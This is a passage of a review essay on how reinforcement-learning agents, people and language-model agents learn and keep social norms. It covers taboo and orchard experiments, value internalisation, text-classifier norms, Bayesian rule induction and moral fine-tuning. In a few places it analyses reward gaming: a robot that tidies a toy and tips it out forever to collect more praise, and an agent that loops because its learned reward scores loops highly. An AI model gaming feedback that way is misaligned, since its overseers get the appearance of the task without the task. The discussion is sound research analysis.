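A taboo on pink berries helps with this. An agent that eats one is marked by a change of colour, which the others can see but it can't. An agent gains 15 points for firing at a marked agent and loses 20 for firing at an unmarked one. The target loses 35 points either way. The offender therefore loses points soon after eating the berry, which makes the link between the two easier to learn, as guilt and envy did in Harvest.

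Groups with the taboo earned more than groups without it, even though each punishment of an offender reduces the group's total by 20 points. When Köster and colleagues added a taboo on a harmless berry, the agents learned faster to enforce and obey the rules, and the group earned even more.

The explanation is that enforcement carries over from one taboo to another. Offenders look the same whichever berry they have eaten, so an extra taboo gives agents more practice at catching them. Learning to avoid a particular berry doesn't carry over, but once agents are good at catching offenders, they learn sooner to avoid the poisonous berry.

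The benefit depends on how much the pointless rule takes away from the group. In this experiment it took away little, because there were plenty of other berries. A taboo on the group's main food could easily do more harm than good. The benefit should also shrink with time, since agents that are good at enforcement no longer need the practice.

The experimenters chose the taboos, marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where people could take a declared outlaw's property without repercussions. An agent can enforce a rule here without knowing what it forbids, because it only has to fire at marked agents. The experiment is therefore evidence about how agents learn to uphold an existing norm, but it doesn't address how they might discover one.

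The simulation also offers one possible reason why human societies have so many arbitrary rules about food, dress and greetings. Other researchers have suggested that such rules are a low-effort way to signal membership of a group, or that people keep them because they can't tell which rules matter. The simulation doesn't test these explanations against each other.

### When punishment preserves a bad norm

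Practice at punishing would help a group enforce a harmful rule as well as a useful one. The orchard game shows how a group can get stuck with a norm that is better than none but worse than the alternatives. The table gives a rough calculation of what agents would earn in different orchards if they shared all the berries equally. It sets the number of berries per agent in an evenly mixed orchard to 1.

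| Orchard | Berries per agent | Points for an agent that prefers red | Points for an agent that prefers green |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third of each colour | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| All red | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| All green | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| All blue | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A blue orchard is more than twice as good as a mixed one. But switching from blue to red would double the earnings of half the agents, and the rest would lose only the time spent replanting.

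Several groups in Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments still ended up planting mostly blue. If agents happen to plant blue early on and punish those who don't plant, the classifier learns to classify planting blue as approved, and the group settles on it. A lone agent that tries to change the orchard to red is then unlikely to succeed. Others are more likely to fire at it, and a second hit takes away as many points as ten blue berries give. Its 15 neighbours can also replant whatever it changes. Some of the blue orchards drifted slightly in later training, perhaps because no agent prefers blue.

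The process that sustains a wasteful blue orchard could also sustain more harmful behavior. In the example with grey and red agents, suppose the grey ones are outsiders instead of free riders. If agents happened to hit outsiders three times as often as locals, the classifier would again give a score of 0.60, and agents would gain reward for attacking outsiders, whether or not the outsiders had harmed anybody.

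Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their agents might adopt only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They consider this an advantage for modelling human societies, because real norms can also be inefficient or discriminate against whole classes of people. But it is a serious drawback for a machine that has to live among people, because the agent would learn to punish whatever its neighbours punish and would have no other standard by which to question them.

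### After the carer has gone

Agents in both of these studies obey because others punish them. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) asked what happens when other people's feedback stops. In their simulation, an agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid with three obstacles. It gets 0.4 points from a carer whenever it reaches a green square and loses 0.045 for each step forward.

The carer leaves after 6,000 episodes. An ordinary learning agent then quickly unlearns the behaviour, and its performance drops to zero. This is sensible given its rewards. Going to a square four steps away used to bring 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22 points but now brings −0.18, while turning on the spot carries no penalty.

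The alternative agent stores the carer's rewards and trains a second network to predict them from its situation and action. Once the carer has gone, the agent uses these predictions as internal reward. It kept reaching the green square as often as an agent whose carer had stayed.

This is good evidence of internalisation, because the agent acquired its internal reward from somebody else's reactions. Unlike the internalisers in Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte's simulation, it starts with no information about what it should value. However, the designers supply the mechanism that replaces the carer's reward with the agent's own prediction, and they give the prediction the same weight as the carer's reward.

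The agent could also apply what it had learned to new grids. In one test, it trained with one obstacle while the carer was present, then faced five after the carer left. It kept learning from its internal reward and did significantly better than a copy that stopped learning when the carer left. Its results did not differ significantly from those of an agent that still received the carer's real rewards, but ten runs are too few to show that the two were equally good.

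Internal reward helps in new grids because the network's task is simpler than the policy's. The policy has to get a whole series of moves right to reach the square, while the network only has to recognise whether one action deserves a reward. Its rewards can then train the policy to follow a new route. All the grids contained the same green square, however, so the experiment tested new layouts but not whether the agent could recognise the same value in an unfamiliar kind of situation.

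An agent that leaves its carer too early can learn the wrong behaviour. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the second network on only a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward went up after the carer left, but the agent reached the square less often. It had learned to go round in loops that the network mistakenly scored highly, and the carer was no longer there to correct it. More feedback reduces the risk, since each doubling of the number of rewards cut the network's prediction error to about a tenth.

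Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also tested whether an agent could internalise a reward for helping. A boulder blocked another player's path to the square, and the carer rewarded the agent when that player reached it. An agent without the second network stopped moving the boulder when the carer left, while an agent with that network kept helping in new grids.

The timing of praise matters here. If the carer praised the agent as soon as it had done its part by moving the boulder, the agent would learn that moving boulders was the goal, and might move them when nobody needed to get past. People often avoid such mistakes by working out why somebody is praising them, which this agent can't do. It also can't react to others' behaviour, so the study doesn't test whether it would hold anybody else to the values it has learned.

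### Norms from a children's comic

A carer has to supervise an agent for thousands of episodes. Written examples of good and bad behaviour need less supervision, and an agent can use them in more than one task. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) took such examples from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American comic strip in which Gallant always behaves well and Goofus badly. A text classifier trained on the strip had been up to 90% accurate on its stories, and 83% and 85% accurate on two other collections of text.

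Nahian and colleagues used the classifier to influence agents in three small text-based games:

- In **Playground World**, a child prepares for a match and can help or annoy teammates along the way.
- In **Superhero World**, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery. Beating up an informant and shooting the robbers is quicker than asking for information and persuading the robbers to surrender.
- In **Clerk World**, a post office clerk earns reward for stamping forms and loses the chance of some of it by helping customers.

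The classifier takes sentences as input, so Nahian and colleagues asked people online to write three descriptions of each action. They then tested three ways of using the classifier's scores. In the first, they multiplied the task reward by the score for good behaviour. In the second, they multiplied it by the difference between the scores for good and bad behaviour. In the third, they left the reward alone and used that difference to adjust how likely the agent was to choose each action.

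In Superhero World, agents trained with either reward method almost always took the longer, more peaceful route, while agents without the classifier preferred the violent one. In Clerk World, however, agents trained with either method almost never helped anybody.

Nahian and colleagues suggest that the reward for good behaviour was too small to make up for the lost task reward. The formula suggests a simpler explanation. If stamping a form brings 1 point and has a score of 0.5, the agent gets 0.5. If helping a customer brings no task reward and has a score of 3, the agent gets 0 × 3 = 0. However highly the classifier rates an act of kindness, the agent gets nothing for it unless the act also advances the task. (The formula doesn't explain everything, since agents with one of these rewards chose good actions about 40% of the time in Playground World, where such actions were optional.)

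The agents that helped customers most had no norm in their reward. Instead, a classifier's ratings directly adjusted their choice of actions. This made them behave well two to six times as often as the others, but they earned only about 40% of the highest task score. The result favours keeping norms apart from the task reward, as Neufeld's design does. However, the adjustment can discourage good actions, because it multiplies the agent's score for an action by the classifier's rating, and the score can be negative. For example, a good rating of 2 turns a score of −1 into −2.

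The classifier's judgements were also poor. Nahian and colleagues list its average scores for each action, and subtracting the score for bad behaviour from the score for good behaviour gives some odd results.

| Action | Good minus bad |
|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.163 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.127 |
| Help a customer or co-worker | 0.110 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.035 |
| Persuade the robbers to surrender | 0.015 |
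| Beat the informant | −0.024 |
| Go south | −0.086 |

On these averages, annoying teammates ranks above helping a customer, and walking south ranks below beating an informant. An agent trained this way might also behave differently if someone described the same act in other words. With two of the three sets of descriptions, agents in Superhero World strongly preferred the good actions, but with the third they chose a mixture.

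The classifier was based on language models from 2018 and 2019, and much more capable ones now exist. A better model would probably fix the strangest scores, but developers would still have to decide whose norms the agent should learn. Nahian and colleagues say that the norms they used reflect Western culture and aren't universal. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* adds that children's stories from even ten years ago may contain norms that have since gone out of fashion, so a robot trained on them could help preserve those norms.

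The study goes further than the others in applying a norm to new cases, since the comic contains no superheroes or bank robberies. The agents rate only their own actions, although the same classifier could rate a description of anybody's behaviour. The classifier would also be easy to misuse, because, as Nahian and colleagues point out, reversing the sign of its scores would produce an agent that prefers bad behaviour.

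### Working out the rules by watching

People often learn a norm without reading about it or seeing anyone punished. A visitor who sees everyone walk round a lawn may guess that walking on it is forbidden. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that reason this way, using probability and planning instead of deep learning.

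Each agent starts with a list of 68 possible norms and gives each one a probability of 5%. Some are prohibitions, such as "Don't take apples from somebody else's land". Others are obligations with a deadline, such as "If you are a cleaner and the river is more than 30% dirty, clean it within 20 steps". The agent assumes that everybody knows the norms and otherwise pursues their own interests. When somebody passes up an easy gain, the agent raises its probability that a norm forbids taking it.

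Suppose a neighbour walks past an apple on somebody else's land. To use invented figures, the neighbour leaves it 20% of the time if free to take it, and 90% of the time if following a norm against taking it. Each apple the neighbour leaves therefore multiplies the odds that they follow the norm by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5.

| Apples left alone | Odds in favour of the norm | Probability of the norm |
|---|---|---|
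| 0 | 0.053 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.24 | 19% |
| 2 | 1.07 | 52% |
| 3 | 4.8 | 83% |
| 4 | 21.6 | 96% |

Oldenburg and Tan's agents obey a norm once its probability reaches 95%, so four observations would be enough. If the neighbour then took an apple, that would multiply the odds by 0.1/0.8 and lower the probability to 73%.

In the experiments, a newcomer joined three experienced agents who followed five norms about apples, payment and cleaning. It learned most of the norms within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Tan contrast this with the millions of steps agents need to learn norms by trial and error. The comparison is a little unfair because, unlike an ordinary deep learning agent, theirs start with a model of the environment, a full view of what others do, and a list of possible norms that includes the right ones.

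The newcomer also believed in many norms that didn't exist. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real (4 of about 13). For example, it concluded that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55% dirty. It had never seen anyone move when it was that dirty, but only because the cleaners never let it get that dirty. It also doubted a real rule, that farmers must pay their cleaners. The farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the newcomer gave the rule a probability of only about 40%.

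In another experiment, new agents regularly replaced old ones and had to learn the norms from those that remained. The prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but obligations tended to disappear even with lifetimes of 600 steps. Obligations applied to particular roles, so a young cleaner could learn its duties from only one other agent.

Groups that began with no norms also came to agree on some, because agents tried out rules they thought might exist and others took this as evidence that the rules were real. Many of these norms were silly. In about 6 of 13 runs, the group came to believe that nobody may move while facing east. Nobody punished agents for breaking this rule, so a group can get stuck with a pointless norm even without sanctions, as long as its members are motivated to obey whatever norms they believe exist.

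That motivation is a penalty the designers set by hand. An apple is worth 1 point, moving takes away 0.01 and breaking a prohibition takes away 1, so taking a forbidden apple leaves an agent 0.01 points worse off. If the apple were worth 2 points, the agent would gain by taking it. The agents therefore learn what the norms are, but their reason for following them is a fixed penalty, like the guilt in Tzeng's queue. Oldenburg and Tan deliberately separate learning norms from being motivated to follow them because, they argue, designers can often simply build in the motivation to comply.

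Explicit rules should be easier to apply to new cases than a classifier's response to an image. A rule about apples on other people's land covers any apple and any owner, and people can read and correct it. But the experiments didn't test the agents in a different environment, and an agent would apply a false rule to new cases as easily as a true one.

The agents can also recognise when somebody else breaks a rule, but they don't object. A theft only makes them less sure that theft is forbidden. Oldenburg and Tan suggest adding sanctions, which would give agents both evidence of a norm and a reason to follow it. An agent that saw a thief punished could then become more confident that theft was forbidden.

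## Human studies: do people learn norms through reward and emotion

The newcomer in Oldenburg and Tan's simulation learned its neighbours' norms by watching them. People seem to learn norms about offers of money in a similar way. They form an expectation, correct it after each offer, and feel pleasure or displeasure at the difference between the offer and what they expected. This closely resembles reinforcement learning, although the money alone can't explain what they do next.

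### Learning what to expect from an offer

Xiang, Lohrenz and Montague (2013), in *Computational Substrates of Norms and Their Violations during Social Exchange*, had 127 people play 60 rounds of the ultimatum game. In each round, the participant could accept or reject an offered share of $20. Participants believed they had a new partner each round, but the researchers drew the offers from distributions with an average of $4, $8 or $12.

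The most useful comparison is between a group that first received 30 low offers and a group that first received 30 high offers. Both then received 30 medium offers of about $8. In this second half, the people used to low offers rejected offers of $6 to $8 less often than those used to high offers, and felt happier about them.

Xiang and colleagues modelled each person's expected offer, μ, with a rule that amounts to

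μ ← μ + (x − μ)/k

where x is the new offer and k is the number of offers so far plus 4. This has the same form as the Q-learning correction, except that the learning rate 1/k shrinks with experience. The expectation starts at $10. Here is what the model gives for a $7 offer in round 31, if the earlier offers matched their averages exactly.

| Earlier offers | Expected offer | Error for an offer of $7 |
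|---|---|---|
| 30 offers of $4 | $4.71 | +$2.29 |
| 30 offers of $12 | $11.76 | −$4.76 |

Xiang and colleagues call this difference a norm prediction error. For each dollar it increased, people rated their feelings about 0.6 points higher on a nine-point scale.

To explain the rejections, the model subtracts a penalty from the value of any offer that falls short of the expectation. For the median person, the penalty was 1.75 points per dollar of shortfall. After 30 high offers, that person values the $7 offer at about 7 − 1.75 × 4.6 = −1.1 (the shortfall is slightly smaller here because the expectation has already moved). Rejecting is worth 0, so it's the better choice. After 30 low offers, there is no shortfall, so the $7 offer is worth 7.

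An agent that only collected money would accept both offers. As Xiang and colleagues point out, a change in expected offers gives a reward-seeking learner no reason to turn money down. People must therefore have some other motive, and an internal penalty for norm violations is one way to represent it. This supports the looser version of Tzeng's claim. It also counts against the inequity-aversion formula that Hughes and colleagues gave their agents in 2018. A $7 offer is equally unequal for both groups, so the formula can't explain why they reacted differently.

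I would be cautious about the word "norm", though.

In the model, "norm" means the average of recent offers, which fits the definition of a norm as a regularity better than the definition that includes approval. Someone used to offers of $4 may accept $7 because it is a pleasant surprise, while still thinking that $10 would be fair. Participants rated how they felt about the offers, so the ratings don't show what they thought a proposer ought to give.

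The model also has a weight for guilt about receiving more than the norm, but the estimates are hard to interpret. The weight ranges from 0 to 1, with a published mean of 0.46 and a median of 0. Those figures are possible only if nearly half the participants had weights close to 1, yet the text mentions only a few people with any guilt.

### Reward signals in the brain

Participants played the game in a brain scanner. Their norm prediction errors correlated with activity in the ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, regions that also respond to unexpected money or juice. The anterior insula responded to offers far above or far below what participants expected, so its activity can't simply reflect disapproval.

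*Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action* (FeldmanHall, Son and Heffner, 2018) reviews many similar findings. Reward regions in the brain respond to fair offers, to mutual cooperation and to punishing a cheat, even when the punisher pays to do it. In a trust game studied by King-Casas and colleagues, a signal in the caudate, another reward region, at first appeared when people saw whether a partner had repaid them. As they got to know the partner, it appeared earlier. Temporal-difference errors shift the same way, because once a cue reliably predicts a reward, the error occurs at the cue rather than at the reward.

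The review also cites Klucharev and colleagues, who found reward-like brain signals in studies of conformity. A natural interpretation is that disagreeing with a group acts as an error, which moves a person's opinion towards the group's.

These signals, like the brain activity in the guilt studies, have more than one possible explanation. One meta-analysis in the review found that decisions to trust were likely to engage the ventral striatum in repeated games but not in one-off games, where the partner has no later chance to return the favour. FeldmanHall and colleagues conclude that people value reciprocity, but the pattern would also make sense if people were anticipating repayment, an extrinsic reward.

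### A common language for theories of compliance

*A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance* (Morris and Cushman, 2018) uses reinforcement learning to state rival explanations of why people obey norms. The aim is to identify which variable in a person's decision a norm changes. In the queue example, the norm could change at least three variables.

| What the norm changes | Why she waits | If nobody complains any more |
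|---|---|---|
| Her reward | Pushing in feels bad in itself | She keeps waiting |
| The consequences she predicts | She expects complaints | She stops waiting once she finds out |
| The stored value of waiting | Waiting has worked well before | She stops gradually, as experience changes the value |

The last two rows match the familiar distinction between planning ahead and acting out of habit. *Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) had already applied a similar distinction, between the value of actions and the value of outcomes, to moral judgement, which psychologists often describe as a contest between emotion and reason.

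If people follow norms out of habit, they should follow them more when they have no time to think. Several studies have found that people cooperate more when hurried, but time pressure may just make them kinder, whatever the norm. One study tried to separate these explanations by encouraging some participants to compete, and they too cooperated more when hurried. But Morris and Cushman point out that the encouragement barely worked, since it changed average contributions by about one cent out of forty. They note that the ideal experiment would vary both the norm and the time pressure, and that in many cases nobody had run it.

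The framework makes theories easier to compare, but it isn't evidence that people learn norms from reward. Somebody who waits in a queue can be described as maximising a reward for waiting, whatever is going on in her head. Other researchers give reward a smaller role. Colombo (2013), in *Two Neurocomputational Building Blocks of Social Norm Compliance*, sketches an account that combines reinforcement learning with Bayesian inference. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, list reinforcement learning as one of several existing explanations, along with shared intentionality and adaptations specific to norms.

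### When feelings and money come apart

Heffner, Son and FeldmanHall (2021), in *Emotion Prediction Errors Guide Socially Adaptive Behavior*, found that people's feelings add quite a lot to a prediction of their behaviour, even when we know how much money they expected and how much they got. In Broekens's theory, distress is a negative reward prediction error, so feelings should add little to that prediction if the reward is money.

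In their first experiment, 364 people played the ultimatum game as the responder or decided on the responder's behalf. Before each offer, they predicted the amount and marked on a grid how pleasant and aroused they expected to feel. After seeing the offer, they marked how they actually felt.

This gives two kinds of error, which can differ. Suppose Becka expects to get $2 out of $10 and doesn't expect to mind. She gets $2 but minds a lot, so her reward error is zero and her emotion error is large and negative.

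People rejected more offers when the money was less than they had expected, and also when they felt worse than they had expected. On a common scale, the difference between expected and actual pleasantness predicted rejection more strongly than the difference between expected and actual money. A second, preregistered experiment with 228 people found the same result. The result also held when Heffner and colleagues allowed each extra dollar to matter less than the one before.

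The evidence that both errors matter is stronger than the evidence for their ranking. In a third experiment, 73 people played a game in which they could sometimes compensate themselves without punishing anyone. Errors in pleasantness again predicted punishment, but no better than reward errors did. When the analysis of the first experiment left out expectations, the size of the offer predicted rejection better than the person's feelings did.

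Heffner and colleagues use "reward" for external things such as money, so their results do not show that emotion is separate from reward in the sense used for learning agents. An agent's internal penalty for guilt would count as emotion in their comparison. Their results therefore count against models in which only money matters, but are compatible with a reward that has an internal part.

There are two further reasons for caution. People reported their feelings after seeing the offer and just before choosing, so someone who had already decided to reject it may have reported feeling worse. The errors predicted how people responded to the current offer, which isn't the same as learning from it. Heffner, Frömer and colleagues' follow-up, *Separable neural signals for reward and emotion prediction errors*, used EEG to look for the two signals while people learned about others.

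It is also unclear whether bystanders react the same way. The third parties in these experiments decided on a responder's behalf, and *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* suggests that they may have taken the bad offer as a personal slight.

People feel a range of emotions besides anger when they reject a bad offer. *A probabilistic map of emotional experiences during competitive social interactions* used a neural network to estimate which emotions people felt when they punished such an offer. Sadness came first at 13.5%, followed by disappointment at 12.8% and disgust at 12.5%. Anger was fifth at 10.3%. The differences are small, but they suggest that a designer who programs agents to punish out of anger leaves out much of what people feel.

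### Praise as a message

Ho, MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman found that people who give feedback use reward and punishment to communicate, so a learner that simply maximises the feedback can learn the wrong behaviour.

Suppose a parent is teaching a household robot to put away a toy. The parent gives the robot 1 point for picking the toy up, 1 point for putting it in the box, and −1 for tipping it out again. The discount rate γ is 0.9.

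| What the robot does | Feedback | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Tidies up and stops | +1, +1 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 |
| Tidies up, tips the toy out and starts again, forever | +1, +1, −1, repeated | 1.09/(1 − 0.729) = 4.0 |

The robot earns more reward by never finishing. Each piece of feedback is sensible on its own, but the robot gains points overall each time it tidies the toy away and tips it out again. The chance to tidy up again is worth 1.71 points (0.9 × 1.9), so the parent would have to deduct more than that for tipping the toy out, which people rarely calculate before saying "no".

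A child who understands the praise as "toys belong in the box" doesn't have this problem, because tipping the toy out goes against that rule even if it would earn more points. The child also won't be confused when the praise stops, since a parent may stop praising because the child has understood. The ordinary learner in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulation, by contrast, gave up once its carer had left.

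This is a problem for Tzeng's proposal to treat normative information as reward. David's coldness towards Becka matters because of what she concludes from it. An agent could still turn that conclusion into a reward, but it would first have to interpret the coldness, as Oldenburg and Tan's agents interpret behaviour.

### What people infer from a partner's emotions

The same expression can mean opposite things. A partner who smiles after you both cooperate is probably pleased that it went well for both of you, but one who smiles after cheating you is probably pleased with the money. An agent that counted every smile as +0.5 would treat the two smiles the same.

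*A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* (Terada, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) models how people draw such conclusions. It uses data from an earlier experiment in which 711 people played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a partner with a scripted strategy and scripted facial expressions. "Cooperative" partners showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the participant. "Competitive" partners did the reverse, and a third set kept a neutral expression.

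The model estimates the partner's social value orientation, an angle that measures how much weight they give to others' outcomes, by inferring which values would explain their expression. As an invented example, suppose that after exploiting somebody, a considerate partner shows regret 80% of the time and a selfish one 20% of the time, and that both show joy otherwise. If both types seem equally likely at first, regret raises the probability that the partner is considerate to 80%, while joy lowers it to 20%.

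The model's estimates correlated at 0.36 with participants' final ratings of their partner's reputation. Its predictions of whether the partner would cooperate in the last round correlated at 0.42 with what participants expected. Both correlations are moderate, accounting for about 13% and 18% of the variation.

Some of that agreement may have little to do with emotions. Half the partners played a generous strategy and half an extortionate one, and both the model and the participants expected more cooperation from the generous partners. A model that ignored faces might also have done fairly well, but Terada and colleagues don't report how such a model would have performed. The original experiment provides better evidence that the expressions mattered, because the final reputation ratings varied with the partner's expressions as well as its strategy.

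The partners' emotions were scripted, so participants were inferring values that nobody held. People can use expressions as evidence, but this means a cheat may benefit from looking sorry. Tzeng's agents avoid this problem only because their displays are always sincere.

### Working for a good reputation

Learning agents are rarely compared with people playing the same game. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison in Cleanup, the river-cleaning game. In the study, 120 people played in groups of five. In one condition, each player had a different colour and everyone could see how much each player had recently cleaned. In the second, the other players all looked alike and this information was missing.

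The simulated agents had an internal reward for keeping up with the group:

internal reward = −α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is the agent's own cleaning and c̄ is the group's average. The weight α was between 2.4 and 3.0, and β was between 0.16 and 0.20, so agents lose much more for cleaning less than the average than for cleaning more. With mid-range weights and a group average of 10, an agent that cleans 6 units loses 2.7 × 4 = 10.8 points, while one that cleans 14 loses 0.18 × 4 = 0.72.

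Both people and agents cleaned more and collected more apples when they were identifiable. Both also took turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories.

The effect of anonymity on the agents is partly built in, because their internal reward depends on information about who has cleaned, and the researchers scrambled that information in the anonymous condition. Turn-taking is a better test because the reward formula doesn't include it. Identifiability affected turn-taking in the same direction in agents and people, but the size of the effect differed. The published statistics imply that it explained about 71% of the relevant variation among agents and only about 9% among people.

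The agents may also take turns for different reasons than people do. Hughes and colleagues suggest that agents exploring at random are very unlikely to stay within separate territories long enough to discover that this works. People don't start by moving at random, but they may have learned from other video games to explore the whole map. Hughes and colleagues don't claim that concern for reputation must drive people in the game.

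They argue that the internal reward mainly nudges learning in a useful direction, because by the end of training it is tiny compared with the reward from apples. That doesn't follow, because agents rarely incur a penalty that works, so the total would be small even if they still needed it. Removing the penalty after training, as suggested earlier for guilt, would show whether they did.

### A guilt weight taken from people

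Designers chose the guilt weight for nearly all the agents so far. Mehta and Shah tried to measure it in people instead in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026). They used existing data from 40 people who chose between a safe payoff and a 50/50 lottery. Sometimes the choice affected only the participant, sometimes it also affected a partner, and sometimes the partner chose for both. Every few rounds, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

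Mehta and Shah ran a regression that explains each change in happiness by the outcomes since the last rating:

change in happiness = constant + Σ βⱼnⱼ + participant's own constant + error

Here nⱼ is the number of outcomes of type j, and βⱼ is the effect of one such outcome. They defined guilt as the extra unhappiness people felt about a partner's bad result when they had made the choice themselves:

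w = β(partner's bad result, partner chose) − β(partner's bad result, participant chose)

The estimate was w = 1.118. The researchers then trained pairs of agents on a similar lottery task. If an agent chose the lottery and its partner's result fell below the lottery's average, the agent lost w points for each point of the shortfall.

For example, suppose the safe option pays 7 and the lottery pays 30 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 15. Half the time, the partner gets 0 and falls 15 short of the average, so the average shortfall is 7.5. With w = 1, the lottery is worth 15 − 7.5 = 7.5, and the agent takes it. With w = 1.118, the lottery is worth about 6.6, and the agent chooses the safe option.

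| Guilt weight | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.398 |
| 1.118 (from the regression) | 0.459 |
| People choosing for themselves and a partner | 0.484 |

The agents with the measured weight came closest to people, which Mehta and Shah take as evidence that human data can set the size of a guilt penalty. But the estimate of the weight is far too imprecise to support that. Its standard error is 7.39, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −13 to +16, which is compatible with very strong guilt, no guilt, or people feeling better about a partner's bad luck when they caused it. If there were no guilt, an estimate at least this high would turn up 44% of the time. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the result isn't significant and call the weight a prior. Their title calls it "neurally grounded", but they calculated it from choices, outcomes and happiness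 ratings, without using the brain scans.

The units are an even bigger problem. The weight w is in happiness points per bad result in the regression but in payoff points per point of shortfall in the agents' reward, and nothing connects the two scales. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have given a weight of about 0.11, and the agents would probably have chosen the safe option 10% to 15% of the time.

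The good match therefore looks like luck. The rate of safe choices rose with each increase in the weight, so some weight was bound to match the human rate. If the rate kept rising at the same pace, a weight of about 1.17 would match it exactly, and a designer could find that weight by trial and error without measuring people's guilt. Mehta and Shah tried only four weights and trained each version with a single random seed, so the gap between 0.398 and 0.459 might come from chance differences in training.

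A single choice rate is also very easy to match. An agent that chose "safe" at random 48.4% of the time would match people perfectly without any guilt. The agents' penalty could equally represent ordinary caution, since many people dislike risk even when nobody else is affected, whereas an agent without guilt in this task only maximizes its average payoff. The comparison uses only the human rate for choices that affected a partner, so it can't separate guilt from a general dislike of risk.

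A stronger test would estimate each person's guilt from one set of choices and use it to predict which lotteries that person turns down in another set. It would also check that the prediction fails for choices that affect nobody else. This dataset is probably too small for this test, with 40 people and a standard error more than six times the estimate.

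## Language-model agents: norms by reward, by prompt and by observation

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which includes etiquette guides, court reports and complaints about people who push into queues. Developers can turn such a model into an agent by describing a situation in a prompt and treating the model's reply as its action. Unlike the agents in the earlier experiments, this agent can usually identify pushing in as rude before it receives any reward or punishment.

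Reward therefore has a different role here. A Q-learner has to discover from reward what to do, whereas reward makes a language model more likely to do some of the things it could already do. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so that it doesn't lose its command of language. For a single choice, the best new probability of each action is then proportional to

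old probability × exp(reward/β)

where β is the strength of that penalty. Suppose β is 1 and waiting in a queue brings 2 points more than pushing in. Training then multiplies the odds of waiting by about 7.4. A model that used to wait 20% of the time would wait 65% of the time, and one that used to wait 80% of the time would wait 97% of the time. A model that gave waiting a one-in-a-million chance would still almost never wait.

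### Moral rewards for a small model

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) took the moral rewards they had designed for simpler learners and used them to fine-tune, or further train, Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model with about 2 billion parameters. The model played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, against either a tit-for-tat player or another learning model. The prompt gave the payoffs and both players' last moves, but it called the moves "action1" and "action2" and never named the game, to make the model less likely to repeat what it had learned about the game in earlier training.

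They compared four rewards. The table works out which move each one favours if the agent looks only one round ahead.

| Reward | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | Defect | Defect |
| Only a penalty for defecting against a cooperator | Cooperate | No preference |
| Both players' points added together | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Own points, minus that penalty (if above 1) | Cooperate | Defect |

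The penalty does not determine the choice in the "no preference" entry, so the original model's tendencies may.

Rewarding an agent for both players' points makes it easy to exploit. If its partner always defects, cooperating gives the pair 4 points and defecting gives them 2, so the agent keeps cooperating and scores nothing itself. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites studies in which ethical constraints encouraged language models to cooperate but could leave them open to exploitation by selfish partners.

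Tennant and colleagues report that their models learned the moral strategies. They also trained some models with the points each model earned as its reward for half the episodes and a moral reward for the other half, and found that this could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy. By "unlearn" they mean that the model changes its priorities, so it may still be able to use the selfish strategy. Certain moral strategies also carried over to several other matrix games, which are games fully described by a table of payoffs.

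The transfer tests matter because "action1" meant cooperating in the main training prompt. A model could earn the highest total for the pair by always answering "action1", without learning anything about cooperation. The prompt also included a question about which action would score the most points, while the moral rewards favoured something else, so the model may have learned a norm, or it may have learned to ignore the question. Tennant and colleagues first posted the study in October 2024, and far more capable models have appeared since.

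Developers can also give a model moral preferences without rewarding it. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes calculating the best choices for a selfish player and for a morally motivated one in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first. GPT-4o then learned to copy one set or the other. This method replaces trial and error with worked examples, but a researcher still has to write the formula that defines a moral player's preferences.

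### Fifty norms that no model could know in advance

If a language model keeps a familiar norm, it may just be remembering it. To find out whether models can learn a new norm, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, invented 50 arbitrary ones, much like the "silly rules" about harmless berries. Here are four of them:

- Nobody may leave by the bottom door.
- Agents may move only on even-numbered turns.
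- The queue must go two steps to the right and then straight away from the counter.
- Orange agents sit at the top left, green ones at the bottom left and blue ones at the bottom right.

A newcomer enters a simulated café that holds six to ten agents. It has two goals, such as reaching the counter and then leaving, and it doesn't know the norm. Any agent can break the norm, but a red X then appears on it for one step, and everybody can see it. The newcomer's reward is

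reward = task reward − 20 × (1 if it receives an X, 0 if not)

Each goal brings 10 points, so one violation cancels the points from both goals. Each step takes away 0.1 points and each collision takes away 5. With these numbers, the newcomer never gains by breaking the norm on the way to goals it could have reached without breaking it. The hard part is finding out what the norm is.

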